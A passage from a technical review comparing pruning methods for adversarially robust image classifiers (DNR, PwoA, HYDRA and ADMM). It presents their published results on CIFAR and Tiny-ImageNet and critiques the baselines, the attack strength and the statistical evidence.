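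Kundu and colleagues say the pull discourages changes to large weights unless the changes are needed to reduce the loss. However, the formula depends only on how far a weight has moved, not on how large the weight is.

The pull is also very weak at the published settings. With ρ = 0.0001 and β = 0.5, it adds 0.00005(θ − z) to the gradient. The coefficient for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is ten times larger. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches, and a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum of 0.9 gives an effective step size of about 1. So the pull closes at most 391 × 0.00005, or about 2%, of the gap between θ and z in an epoch. From epoch 80 the learning rate drops in stages, finally to less than a hundredth of its starting value, and the effect shrinks with it.

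### The algorithm

1. Draw random weights, mask them to the target sparsity and copy the result to z.
2. For each batch, compute the clean loss and the pull towards z, then run PGD and compute the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Update the momentum and the weights with the combined gradient, and reapply the mask so that removed weights stay at zero.
4. After the last batch of the epoch, work out each layer's share of the total momentum, remove the smallest weights and regrow the same number elsewhere.
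5. Copy the masked weights to z, lower p and start the next epoch.

The first five epochs use only clean images and leave out the pull. A run on CIFAR-10 takes 200 epochs. At 95.4% sparsity, a ResNet-18 has about 518,000 nonzero weights. The rule replaces roughly half of them after the first epoch, roughly a quarter halfway through the run, and almost none at the end.

In step 4, the 2021 conference version, *DNR*, multiplies each layer's momentum share by the total momentum to get the number of weights to regrow. A reimplementation has to multiply the share by the number of removed weights instead, as in sparse momentum, or the sparsity would drift.

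DNR can also prune whole channels, ranking them by the sum of their squared weights and regrowing those whose momentum is largest overall.

### Against ADMM and lasso

Kundu and colleagues compared DNR with two other robust pruning methods, ADMM and lasso, on CIFAR-10. They ran ADMM in three stages (dense training, ADMM pruning and masked retraining), using the 30 epochs and ρ of 0.001 from Ye and colleagues. One version of ADMM had layer budgets chosen with prior knowledge of the network, and the other gave nearly the same budget to every layer except the first. The lasso method penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of setting a limit.

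Both attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), use a perturbation limit of 8/255. FGSM takes one full-size step. The table's results for DNR without the pull come from a separate ablation. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Method | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ADMM, chosen budgets | 94.0 | 86.34 | 49.52 | 40.62 |
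| VGG16 | ADMM, near-equal budgets | 94.9 | 83.87 | 42.46 | 32.87 |
| VGG16 | Lasso | 50.2 | 83.24 | 50.32 | 42.01 |
| VGG16 | DNR without the pull | about 95 | 87.01 | 50.09 | 40.62 |
| VGG16 | DNR | 95.2 | 86.74 | 52.92 | 43.21 |
| ResNet-18 | ADMM, chosen budgets | 93.2 | 87.15 | 54.65 | 46.57 |
| ResNet-18 | ADMM, near-equal budgets | 94.9 | 86.10 | 50.49 | 42.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Lasso | 85.4 | 85.92 | 55.20 | 46.80 |
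| ResNet-18 | DNR without the pull | about 95 | 87.45 | 53.52 | 45.33 |
| ResNet-18 | DNR | 95.4 | 87.32 | 55.13 | 47.35 |

Under PGD attack, DNR is more accurate than ADMM with chosen budgets, by 2.6 points on VGG16 and 0.8 on ResNet-18, while keeping fewer weights. It is also slightly more accurate than lasso, at far higher sparsity. When ADMM uses near-equal budgets, it trails DNR by 10.3 points on VGG16 and 5.1 on ResNet-18.

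The mixed loss probably explains the high clean accuracy. The pruned ADMM ResNet-18 here reaches 87.15%, while the dense ResNet-18 that Ye and colleagues trained only on perturbed images reached 82.71%, with somewhat higher robust accuracy. Kundu and colleagues may therefore have used the mixed loss for ADMM too, which would make the comparison fairer.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, a VGG16 at 95.2% sparsity had 51.71% accuracy on clean images and 14.46% under PGD, compared with 50.91% and 13.87% for the dense network. The sparse network still had nonzero weights in 98.5% of its channels, so an ordinary chip could skip almost none of the computation. Channel pruning emptied 26% of the channels with little loss of accuracy, but removed only 31% of the weights.

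The evaluation doesn't include the baseline of pruning a dense robust network once and fine-tuning it. DNR's lead over ADMM can't replace that comparison, because this simpler method often comes close to ADMM and might have done so here too, especially with well-chosen budgets.

### Which part of DNR helps?

DNR differs from the ADMM runs in its starting network, pruning schedule, regrowth rule and layer budgets, so comparing their results doesn't show how much each difference contributes. The ablation isolates the effect of the pull, because both versions have regrowth and shifting budgets. The pull raised robust accuracy under PGD by 2.6 points on VGG16 and 2.0 on ResNet-18, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 and 0.1 points. With channel pruning at 50% sparsity, it raised robust accuracy by 1.1 and 2.4 points.

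If the results are taken at face value, DNR's whole lead over ADMM with chosen budgets comes from the pull. Without the pull, DNR has the same robust accuracy as ADMM on VGG16 and is 1.2 points behind on ResNet-18, though at somewhat higher sparsity.

Such a weak pull seems unlikely to produce these gains. The code may apply it more strongly than the formula, or the gains may be partly luck. All four comparisons favor the pull, but four coin flips also land the same way one time in eight. Kundu and colleagues tuned ρ by hand and give one figure per setting, so they may have made more attempts with the pull than without it. They also report the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy on the test set. Since robust accuracy varies so much between checkpoints, two similar runs could differ by two points because their clean accuracy peaked at different epochs.

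The evidence from ordinary training is mixed. Without perturbed images in training, DNR reached a 6.50% clean error on a VGG16 at 97.1% sparsity, compared with 7.00% for sparse momentum at 96.9%. This is consistent with the pull helping, but the figures come from different papers with different training settings. In the mixed-loss ablation, the pull lowered clean accuracy every time.

Nobody has tested DNR without regrowth or with fixed layer budgets. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer tested both changes on sparse momentum, but only with clean images. The table gives their test error in percent, and the lower rows give the change from the full method.

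| Budgets | Weights to regrow | VGG16, CIFAR-10, 95% sparsity | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Largest momentum | 6.69 | 27.07 |
| Shifting | Random | −0.19 | +7.29 |
| Fixed | Largest momentum | +1.54 | +3.42 |
| Fixed | Random | +1.49 | +9.71 |

On CIFAR-10, shifting the budgets between layers accounts for the entire gain, and regrowing weights at random works as well as using momentum. On ImageNet, shifting the budgets and using momentum both matter. DNR's main results are for CIFAR-10, so its layer budgets probably matter more than its choice of weights to regrow. ADMM's poor results with near-equal budgets also support this, although those networks were slightly sparser too. Kundu and colleagues found that a layer's importance for clean accuracy can differ from its importance for robust accuracy, so budgets from ordinary pruning may not suit robust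 networks.

The most useful extra experiment would have been to run ADMM with the layer budgets that DNR found. Zhao and Wressnegger later tested Robust-ADMM with uneven budgets.

Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a sparse start can work without any pull. Their method, Flying Bird, starts from a random mask. Every few epochs it removes the smallest weights and regrows pruned weights with the largest gradients. A variant also changes the sparsity during training, removing more weights when the gap between training and test robustness widens and restoring some when the validation loss stops improving. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, their sparse methods raised robust accuracy by up to 0.6 points over dense training. These tests mostly used 80% to 90% sparsity, which is easier than DNR's 95%.

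### Attacks

The PGD attack takes seven steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 color levels per step. The total of 17.9 levels is enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16, which the attack on ATMC could not do. As printed, this attack starts from the original image with no random shift.

Kundu and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 with more steps and larger perturbation limits. Either change lowered robust accuracy, which they took as a sign that the network was not merely hiding its gradients. This check is sensible, but like the tests of ATMC, it uses only gradient-based attacks. They didn't use AutoAttack, which came out the same year, or any attack that works without gradients or transfers examples from another network. Chen and colleagues did test their sparse networks with AutoAttack, as well as with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is gradient-based.

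*Toward Adversary-aware Non-iterative Model Pruning through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) extends DNR to DNR++, which adds sparse Gaussian noise to the weights. If the noise stays on during testing, a single PGD run could overestimate robustness, because a fair attack has to average its gradients over many random draws.

### Training cost

DNR needs less training than a three-stage run, but how much less is hard to quantify. DNR takes 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, all but five of them adversarial. Kundu and colleagues report 30 epochs for the ADMM stage, but they don't give the lengths of the other two stages or any running times. If dense training also took 200 epochs and fine-tuning took 100, the three-stage run would need 330, and DNR would use about 40% fewer epochs. Searching for good layer budgets would add ADMM and fine-tuning runs to the three-stage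 method.

DNR doesn't reduce the computation in each epoch, because it simulates sparsity with masks and the chip still multiplies by the zeros. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, who also used masks, estimated that training would be 2.7 to 5.6 times faster with ideal software for sparse convolutions, but at most 1.36 times faster if ordinary software skipped empty channels.

The staged method can have the advantage when a dense robust network is already available, because it then needs only its last two stages, which can be repeated for each target size. DNR has to start again from random weights every time. It can't build on a published robust network, which matters more as the best ones take more compute to train.

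*Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* (2021) also drops the dense stage and keeps the network sparse throughout training. It treats the choice of connections as random sampling guided by the adversarial loss. It reports better results than robust pruning methods that start from dense networks, so a dense start and ADMM's quadratic penalty may both be unnecessary.

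## PwoA: ADMM pruning without new adversarial examples

Unlike DNR, the method in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a published network that another group has already adversarially trained. It is meant for someone who wants to prune that network for a small device but lacks the computing resources to generate adversarial examples again. Jian, Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

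PwoA keeps the ADMM sparsity constraint and replaces the adversarial loss with two terms that need only clean images. Because PwoA uses the same solver as Robust-ADMM, the experiments also help show what the adversarial loss contributes.

### Copying the robust network's outputs

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In PwoA, the teacher T is the published robust network, and the student h is the copy that ADMM prunes. Both compute a score s for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature τ:

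$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

With scores of 9, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001 at τ = 1, but 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at τ = 30. The softened version gives much more weight to how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes. The distillation term is

$$L_D=\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h^\tau(x),\,T^\tau(x)\big)\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Jian and colleagues set τ to 30. At such a high temperature, the term is close to half the average squared difference between the two networks' scores, after subtracting each network's mean score.

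The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so this loss starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. It affects training only after something else has changed the weights, when it penalizes any change in the outputs on clean images. But the adversarial loss is well above zero even for the dense network, and it keeps driving the weights toward more robustness.

### Reducing dependence on the input

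The other term uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. If Z_l is the output of layer l, X the input and Y the label, the term is

$$L_H=\lambda_x\sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_l)-\lambda_y\sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_l)$$

Lowering it makes each layer depend less on the details of the image while keeping the information that identifies the class. For a batch of n images, the estimate is

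$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)\approx\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_XHK_ZH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

K_X contains the similarity between each pair of images, K_Z contains the similarity between the layer's outputs for each pair, and H subtracts the averages. For two images with similarity a and layer outputs with similarity b, the formula reduces to (1 − a)(1 − b), which is zero if the layer gives the same output for both images.

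If the two images have the same label, only the λ_x part remains, which pushes their layer outputs together. If the labels differ, the λ_y part adds −λ_y(1 − b), which pushes the outputs apart as long as λ_y is greater than λ_x(1 − a). On CIFAR-10, λ_y is five times λ_x, so this condition always holds.

The term comes from *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021), which proves that a small HSIC(X, Z) limits how much a small perturbation changes the output on average. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and, as written, applies the same perturbation to every image, whereas an attacker chooses a different one for each.

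In their experiments, adding the term to ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 8.57% to 34.85%, with no loss of clean accuracy. When they dropped the label part, clean accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

### The algorithm

1. Load the robust network and copy its weights to θ.
2. Train θ on clean images to lower λL_D + L_H plus the usual ADMM penalty.
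3. At intervals, run the usual projection and dual update, and raise ρ.
4. After 50 epochs, prune each layer by magnitude.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights with λL_D + L_H, for 100 epochs on CIFAR and 20 on MNIST.

Every layer keeps the same share of its weights, as in Robust-ADMM. The penalty parameter ρ starts at 0.01 and grows by 35% per update until it reaches 1, which takes 16 updates. If the updates come every three epochs, as the settings suggest, ρ reaches 1 near the end of the pruning stage. The set of weights kept by the projection can therefore change early in the stage and settles later. Because u is the scaled dual variable, it should shrink by the same factor whenever ρ grows, but the published algorithm omits this step.

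Following Ye and colleagues, Jian and colleagues chose checkpoints by their combined performance on clean and attacked images. They also tuned the loss weights for each result. PwoA therefore still needs adversarial examples for evaluation, though not for training.

### Clean labels destroy robustness

The five published networks tested are a LeNet for MNIST, a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets for CIFAR-10, and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. The WideResNets have about 46 million weights each. The pruning rates are 4×, 8× and 16×, or 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% sparsity. The attacks are FGSM, PGD with 10 and 20 steps, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR.

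Jian and colleagues pruned with different combinations of the loss terms to separate their effects. "Label loss" in the table is the cross-entropy loss on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Dataset | Dense network | Sparsity | Label loss | Label loss and HSIC | Distillation | Distillation and HSIC (PwoA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
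| MNIST | 98.66 / 91.57 | 75% | 99.18 / 0.00 | 98.54 / 47.49 | 98.67 / 89.28 | 98.66 / 90.00 |
| MNIST | 98.66 / 91.57 | 93.75% | 98.96 / 0.00 | 98.70 / 13.04 | 98.33 / 76.00 | 98.59 / 77.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.24 / 52.61 | 75% | 93.59 / 0.00 | 93.68 / 0.00 | 88.69 / 48.26 | 88.51 / 49.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.24 / 52.61 | 93.75% | 92.87 / 0.00 | 93.14 / 0.00 | 88.30 / 42.01 | 88.51 / 43.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.66 / 28.93 | 75% | 71.55 / 0.00 | 71.83 / 0.00 | 60.91 / 25.52 | 60.92 / 26.44 |
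| CIFAR-100 | 60.66 / 28.93 | 93.75% | 69.89 / 0.00 | 70.54 / 0.00 | 62.34 / 20.11 | 62.53 / 21.43 |

With the label loss alone, robust accuracy is zero in every case and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises by about 10 points, so the network behaves like one trained without adversarial examples. Pruning can't be the main cause of the lost robustness, because distillation keeps most of it at the same sparsity with the same solver.

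Even a small weight on the label loss lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 75% sparsity, with the distillation term weighted at 1,000, adding the label loss with a weight of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 26.44% to 22.52%, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.08%.

Nearly all of PwoA's robustness comes from distillation. The HSIC term adds 0.7 to 1.3 points of robust accuracy. Jian and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, but the gain appears in all nine combinations of dataset and sparsity, so it is probably real.

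On MNIST, the measured loss of robustness depends heavily on the attack. At 93.75% sparsity, PwoA's robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD is 96.34%, about a point below the dense network's. Under AutoAttack, the drop from the dense network is 14 points. Each PGD step is 0.01, so ten steps change a pixel value by at most 0.1, a third of the perturbation limit.

### Do the teacher's outputs carry robustness?

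Jian and colleagues argue that the softened outputs carry properties of the teacher, including its robustness, so a student that copies them becomes robust too. Earlier work gives this claim mixed support. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues trained students on clean CIFAR-10 images using only a teacher's outputs. A robust ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and a student with the same architecture reached 40.13%. With an ordinary, non-robust teacher, the student's robust accuracy was zero.

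But the transfer often failed. When Goldblum and colleagues used adversarially trained WideResNets as teachers for MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, robust accuracy fell from 45.75% to 5.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.36% to 1.30% on CIFAR-100.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, explain why copying a teacher's outputs may not be enough. Two networks can agree on every training image and still respond differently to small changes in those images. For example, the functions x and x + 0.5 sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but the second is about four times as steep there. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the student to match the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised a MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81%, still far below the teacher's 56.68%.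 Their students also trained on the labels, which probably made the transfer harder.

PwoA has an advantage over these students because it starts with the teacher's own weights. Those weights alone are not enough to keep the student robust, since pruning with the label loss also starts from them and ends with no robustness. Copying the teacher's outputs alone is not enough either, as the MobileNetV2 results show. The most likely explanation is that PwoA's student starts out robust and the distillation term keeps it from changing much.

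If so, robustness should fade as pruning forces the weights further from the teacher's, even while the clean outputs still match. This happens on CIFAR-10, where PwoA keeps 93% of the dense network's robust accuracy at 75% sparsity and 82% at 93.75%, the highest sparsity in the paper, with clean accuracy unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the share falls from 91% to 74%. A sparsity of 93.75% is mild for a WideResNet because it leaves almost 3 million weights. Piras and colleagues later tested a ResNet-18 that PwoA had pruned to 99% sparsity and measured only 28.95% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

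### What adversarial examples add

Jian and colleagues also ran PwoA with PGD examples in place of 20% of the clean training images. They gave Robust-ADMM and HYDRA the same 20%. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the same two WideResNets as above.

| Dataset | Sparsity | PwoA, clean images only | PwoA, 20% adversarial | Robust-ADMM, 20% adversarial | HYDRA, 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
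| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 49.03 | 51.07 | 43.31 | 48.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 46.09 | 50.07 | 43.20 | 48.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.75% | 43.33 | 48.44 | 42.61 | 47.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 26.44 | 27.31 | 14.95 | 22.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 24.20 | 26.46 | 12.73 | 22.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.75% | 21.43 | 25.28 | 8.40 | 21.95 |

The two PwoA columns use the same solver, so comparing them gives the best evidence of what adversarial examples contribute. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples add 2.0 points at 75% sparsity, 4.0 at 87.5% and 5.1 at 93.75%. On CIFAR-100, the gain grows from 0.9 to 3.9 points. So a teacher can replace most of the adversarial loss at moderate sparsity, but less of it as sparsity increases.

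It is unclear whether the adversarial examples help choose which weights to keep or help train the ones that remain. Pruning with clean images and then fine-tuning on adversarial ones would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues succeeded with masks from ordinary training, which suggests that the fine-tuning matters more.

The comparison with the other methods is less fair. Robust-ADMM normally trains on adversarial examples only, and with 80% clean images its label loss causes the damage described above. HYDRA used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, but these dense networks were trained with a different method, and Jian and colleagues report that HYDRA does better on networks trained with TRADES. With adversarial examples only, PwoA still beat both methods on three of the four CIFAR networks at 75% sparsity.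 Its lead over HYDRA on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.7 as sparsity rises, and without adversarial examples PwoA is 4.4 points behind at 93.75%.

### How much time it saves

Jian and colleagues claim that Robust-ADMM and HYDRA need 4 to 7 times as much training time to match PwoA's robustness. They base this on results at 75% sparsity, where PwoA does best. On CIFAR-100, the other two methods never matched PwoA's robustness.

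On CIFAR-100, PwoA takes 9.3 hours without adversarial examples. Robust-ADMM takes 2.6 hours on clean images and 12.1 hours when 20% of the images are adversarial. If training time rises linearly with the share of adversarial images, full adversarial training would take about 50 hours, or about five times as long as PwoA, which agrees with the claim. PwoA is slower than plain ADMM on clean images because it also runs the teacher and computes HSIC for every layer.

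However, both Robust-ADMM and PwoA run for 150 epochs, and a simpler method might need far fewer. By the same estimate, about 28 epochs of adversarial training would take 9.3 hours. Jian and colleagues did not test pruning a network once by magnitude and using those epochs to fine-tune it. They also did not test one-shot pruning followed by distillation on clean images, which would show whether PwoA needs ADMM.

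WideResNets pruned with PwoA to 93.75% sparsity had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than narrower WideResNets that had about as many weights and were adversarially trained from scratch for 100 epochs. The difference was 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points on CIFAR-100. The narrower networks had no robust teacher, though, so part of this difference may come from the teacher rather than from pruning.

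## HYDRA's test: ADMM against a learned mask

Most of the evidence on ADMM so far comes from people proposing ADMM methods. Sehwag and colleagues worked on other pruning methods. In 2019 they pruned robust networks by magnitude, and in 2020 they introduced HYDRA, which learns what to prune. They compared HYDRA with Robust-ADMM, starting both from the same dense network.

### The 2019 pipeline

The table gives results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The dense network scored 81.6 / 43.3.

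| Sparsity | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.1 / 40.0 | 84.9 / 31.8 | 80.9 / 41.4 |
| 75% | 63.2 / 28.4 | 85.9 / 32.9 | 80.2 / 40.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 86.1 / 22.9 | 78.4 / 39.8 |

With adversarial fine-tuning, removing 90% of the weights lowers robust accuracy by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.2 points. A WideResNet lost 2.9 points of robust accuracy at the same sparsity. The 40 rounds of pruning and fine-tuning take 200 epochs in total.

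### The objection to magnitude

In the HYDRA paper, Sehwag and colleagues argue that ADMM methods have the same weakness as their own earlier pipeline, because both end by removing the smallest weights. That rule comes from ordinary training, and a small weight may still strongly affect the adversarial loss. They propose choosing which weights to prune by minimizing the adversarial loss directly.

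HYDRA gives every weight in the dense robust network a score and keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a mask. For each batch, it uses only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, generates adversarial examples for that sparse network, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss. The mask is binary and gives no useful gradient, so HYDRA computes the gradient as if the mask were equal to the scores. The scores of removed weights therefore also get gradients, and those weights can return. The scores start in proportion to the dense weights, and every layer keeps the same fraction of its weights. After 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and adversarially fine-tunes the surviving weights from their dense values for 100 epochs.

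### From the same checkpoint

To compare HYDRA with ADMM, Sehwag and colleagues used the same adversarial training method, VGG16 architecture and dense checkpoint as Ye and colleagues. They measured robustness with a PGD attack at 8/255, using 50 steps and ten restarts. On CIFAR-10, the dense network had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 44.2% under attack.

| Sparsity | ADMM, clean / robust | HYDRA, clean / robust | HYDRA's lead |
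|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.3 / 44.4 | 76.6 / 45.1 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| 95% | 72.9 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 44.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| 99% | 55.2 / 34.1 | 59.9 / 37.9 | 4.7 / 3.8 |

Up to 95% sparsity, ADMM keeps almost all of the dense network's robust accuracy, although clean accuracy falls by 6.5 points. At 99%, it keeps 77% of the robust accuracy, while HYDRA keeps 86%.

The two smaller leads could be partly due to chance, since the paper gives only one result per setting. *S2AP* later repeated HYDRA runs on VGG16 and found standard deviations of 0.2 points at 90% sparsity, 0.7 at 95% and 1.4 at 99%. The lead at 99% is harder to attribute to chance, and Zhao and Wressnegger later measured a similar lead of 4.7 points under AutoAttack.

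ADMM also had more training, with 100 epochs of pruning to HYDRA's 20. Both methods used another 100 epochs for dense training and 100 for fine-tuning, so ADMM took 300 epochs in total and HYDRA took 220, a ratio of 1.36. If the dense network is already trained, the totals are 200 and 120, a ratio of 1.67.

### Six more networks

The first version of the HYDRA paper compared the method with ADMM only on VGG16. One NeurIPS reviewer told Sehwag and colleagues that ADMM should be the main comparison because, like HYDRA, it brings robust training into the pruning step. In their reply, they added comparisons on six more networks, all on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity.

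| Network | ADMM, clean / robust | HYDRA, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.7 / 36.1 | 69.0 / 41.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 68.8 / 41.5 | 71.8 / 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 73.9 / 45.3 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 48.3 / 30.9 | 54.2 / 34.1 |
| GoogleNet | 53.4 / 33.8 | 66.7 / 40.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 39.7 / 26.4 |

HYDRA beat ADMM in every comparison. Excluding MobileNet, its average lead was 4.2 points in robust accuracy and 7.5 points in clean accuracy. ADMM still did better than STR, which learns pruning thresholds during training and reached 33.2% robust accuracy on the ResNet-18.

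On MobileNet-v2, ADMM failed to converge and stayed at 10% accuracy, much like the smallest LeNets under adversarial training. MobileNet-v2 is already compact, and some of its layers are tiny. In the standard design, one early layer applies a separate 3 × 3 filter to each of 32 channels, using 288 weights in total. Removing 99% of them leaves about three, so a poor choice of which to keep can cut off most of the signal.

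HYDRA also removes the same share of weights from every layer, so that constraint doesn't make pruning MobileNet impossible. But the paper gives no value of ρ for its ADMM runs, and ADMM can fail when ρ is wrong for the network. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that ADMM can't prune MobileNet at all, though it does suggest that ADMM needs more careful tuning than HYDRA, which used nearly the same settings throughout.

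### Why the magnitude-pruning figures don't settle the question

The HYDRA paper also has results for pruning once by magnitude and then fine-tuning, which is the baseline ADMM needs to beat, but they come from different dense networks. For these experiments, Sehwag and colleagues used the training method from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

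That method first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label 500,000 extra images resembling those in CIFAR-10. It then trains a robust network on the original and extra images together, with the TRADES loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p is the network's set of class probabilities, and β weights the penalty. In tests by Carmon and colleagues, the extra images helped raise robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for an earlier TRADES network.

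The next table shows the VGG16 results with this training. The dense network scored 82.7 / 51.9. The last two columns are for HYDRA with random starting scores (Kaiming-normal) and for a sparse network trained from scratch.

| Sparsity | Magnitude, then fine-tune | HYDRA | HYDRA, random scores | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 | 75.3 / 44.9 | 74.7 / 45.6 |
| 95% | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 72.4 / 42.1 | 71.5 / 42.3 |
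| 99% | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 | 66.3 / 36.5 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

Magnitude pruning's reported robust accuracy is 3.3 points higher than ADMM's at 90% sparsity, and both score 34.1% at 99%. However, magnitude pruning started from a dense network that was 7.7 points more robust.

HYDRA appears in both sets, so it allows a rough comparison between ADMM and magnitude pruning. At the three sparsities, it beats magnitude pruning by 1.8, 3.5 and 7.6 points of robust accuracy, and ADMM by 0.7, 1.1 and 3.8. If HYDRA's lead didn't depend on how the dense network was trained, which is a shaky assumption, ADMM would be ahead of magnitude pruning by about 1, 2 and 4 points.

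The training method can easily change the size of a lead. ADMM also had 100 more epochs of adversarial training than the magnitude baseline, which could account for part of the difference.

The 2019 pipeline is a closer match because it used the same kind of adversarial training as the ADMM runs. At 90% sparsity, its VGG16 lost 3.5 points of robust accuracy, while ADMM's lost none. This comparison also favors ADMM, but the dense networks, attacks and fine-tuning schedules all differ. A direct test would have been to prune the ADMM checkpoint once by magnitude and fine-tune it for 200 epochs.

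### How different are the two rules?

The objection is right that ADMM's last step keeps the largest weights. But by then the adversarial loss and the dual variable have changed the magnitudes, so ADMM doesn't rank the weights by their magnitudes in the dense network.

HYDRA, for its part, relies on magnitude more than the framing suggests. With no pruning epochs, its mask is the magnitude mask. The size of a weight also affects how fast its score changes. If w = θ ⊙ m are the weights in use, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the size of a score by

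$$\Delta|s_j|=-\eta\,\theta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

For a removed weight, −θⱼ ∂L/∂wⱼ estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were restored to its dense value. If that value is small, the weight's score rises slowly even when its gradient is large.

The results with random starting scores show how much this head start matters. At 90% and 95% sparsity, HYDRA with random scores does worse than magnitude pruning and about as well as training from scratch. It beats magnitude pruning only at 99%, by 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Twenty epochs of training on the adversarial loss are enough to correct a magnitude mask, but too few to find an equally good mask starting from random scores.

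ADMM and HYDRA differ mainly in what they train while choosing which weights to prune. ADMM trains the weights, so the remaining ones can adapt to the loss of the others, while HYDRA holds the weights fixed and trains only the mask. Learning a mask can by itself make a network much more robust. Sehwag and colleagues found a mask at 50% sparsity that raised the robust accuracy of a normally trained VGG16 from zero to 43.5% without changing any weights.

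Learning the choice has its own problem, which the two-weight example makes visible. Take the version in which the loss is four times as sensitive to the second weight, so the dense weights are (3, 2) and the best choice is to keep the second. Start the scores at 1 and 0.67, in proportion to the weights, with a learning rate of 0.1:

1. HYDRA keeps the first weight. The gradient at the second is −8, so its score rises by 0.1 × 2 × 8 = 1.6, to 2.27.
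2. HYDRA switches to the second weight. The gradient at the first is −3, so its score rises by 0.9 per step, to 1.9 and then 2.8.
3. HYDRA switches back to the first weight, and the cycle repeats.

The learned mask selects the right weight about 64% of the time, but it keeps switching as long as the learning rate stays constant. ADMM with ρ = 2 settled on the right weight. HYDRA's learning rate decays towards zero, which stops the switching, though not necessarily at the better weight.

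Something similar may happen in real networks. *S2AP* reports that small changes in the scores can greatly change the mask. It therefore trains the scores against small worst-case shifts, and does the same for the weights during fine-tuning. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this raised HYDRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

Magnitude pruning also does worse than HYDRA without adversarial training. When Sehwag and colleagues trained and pruned a VGG16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, HYDRA reached 90.4% clean accuracy at 99% sparsity, compared with 86.1% for magnitude pruning. At 95% sparsity, the gap was 1.4 points. The gaps are wider with adversarial training, but magnitude seems to be a poor criterion for pruning at extreme sparsity under either kind of loss.

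It is hard to say how much of HYDRA's lead over ADMM comes from the pruning rule, because the methods also differ in whether the weights move during pruning, in the starting point for fine-tuning, and in how well their settings suit each network. Fine-tuning ADMM's mask from the original dense weights would have helped separate these effects.

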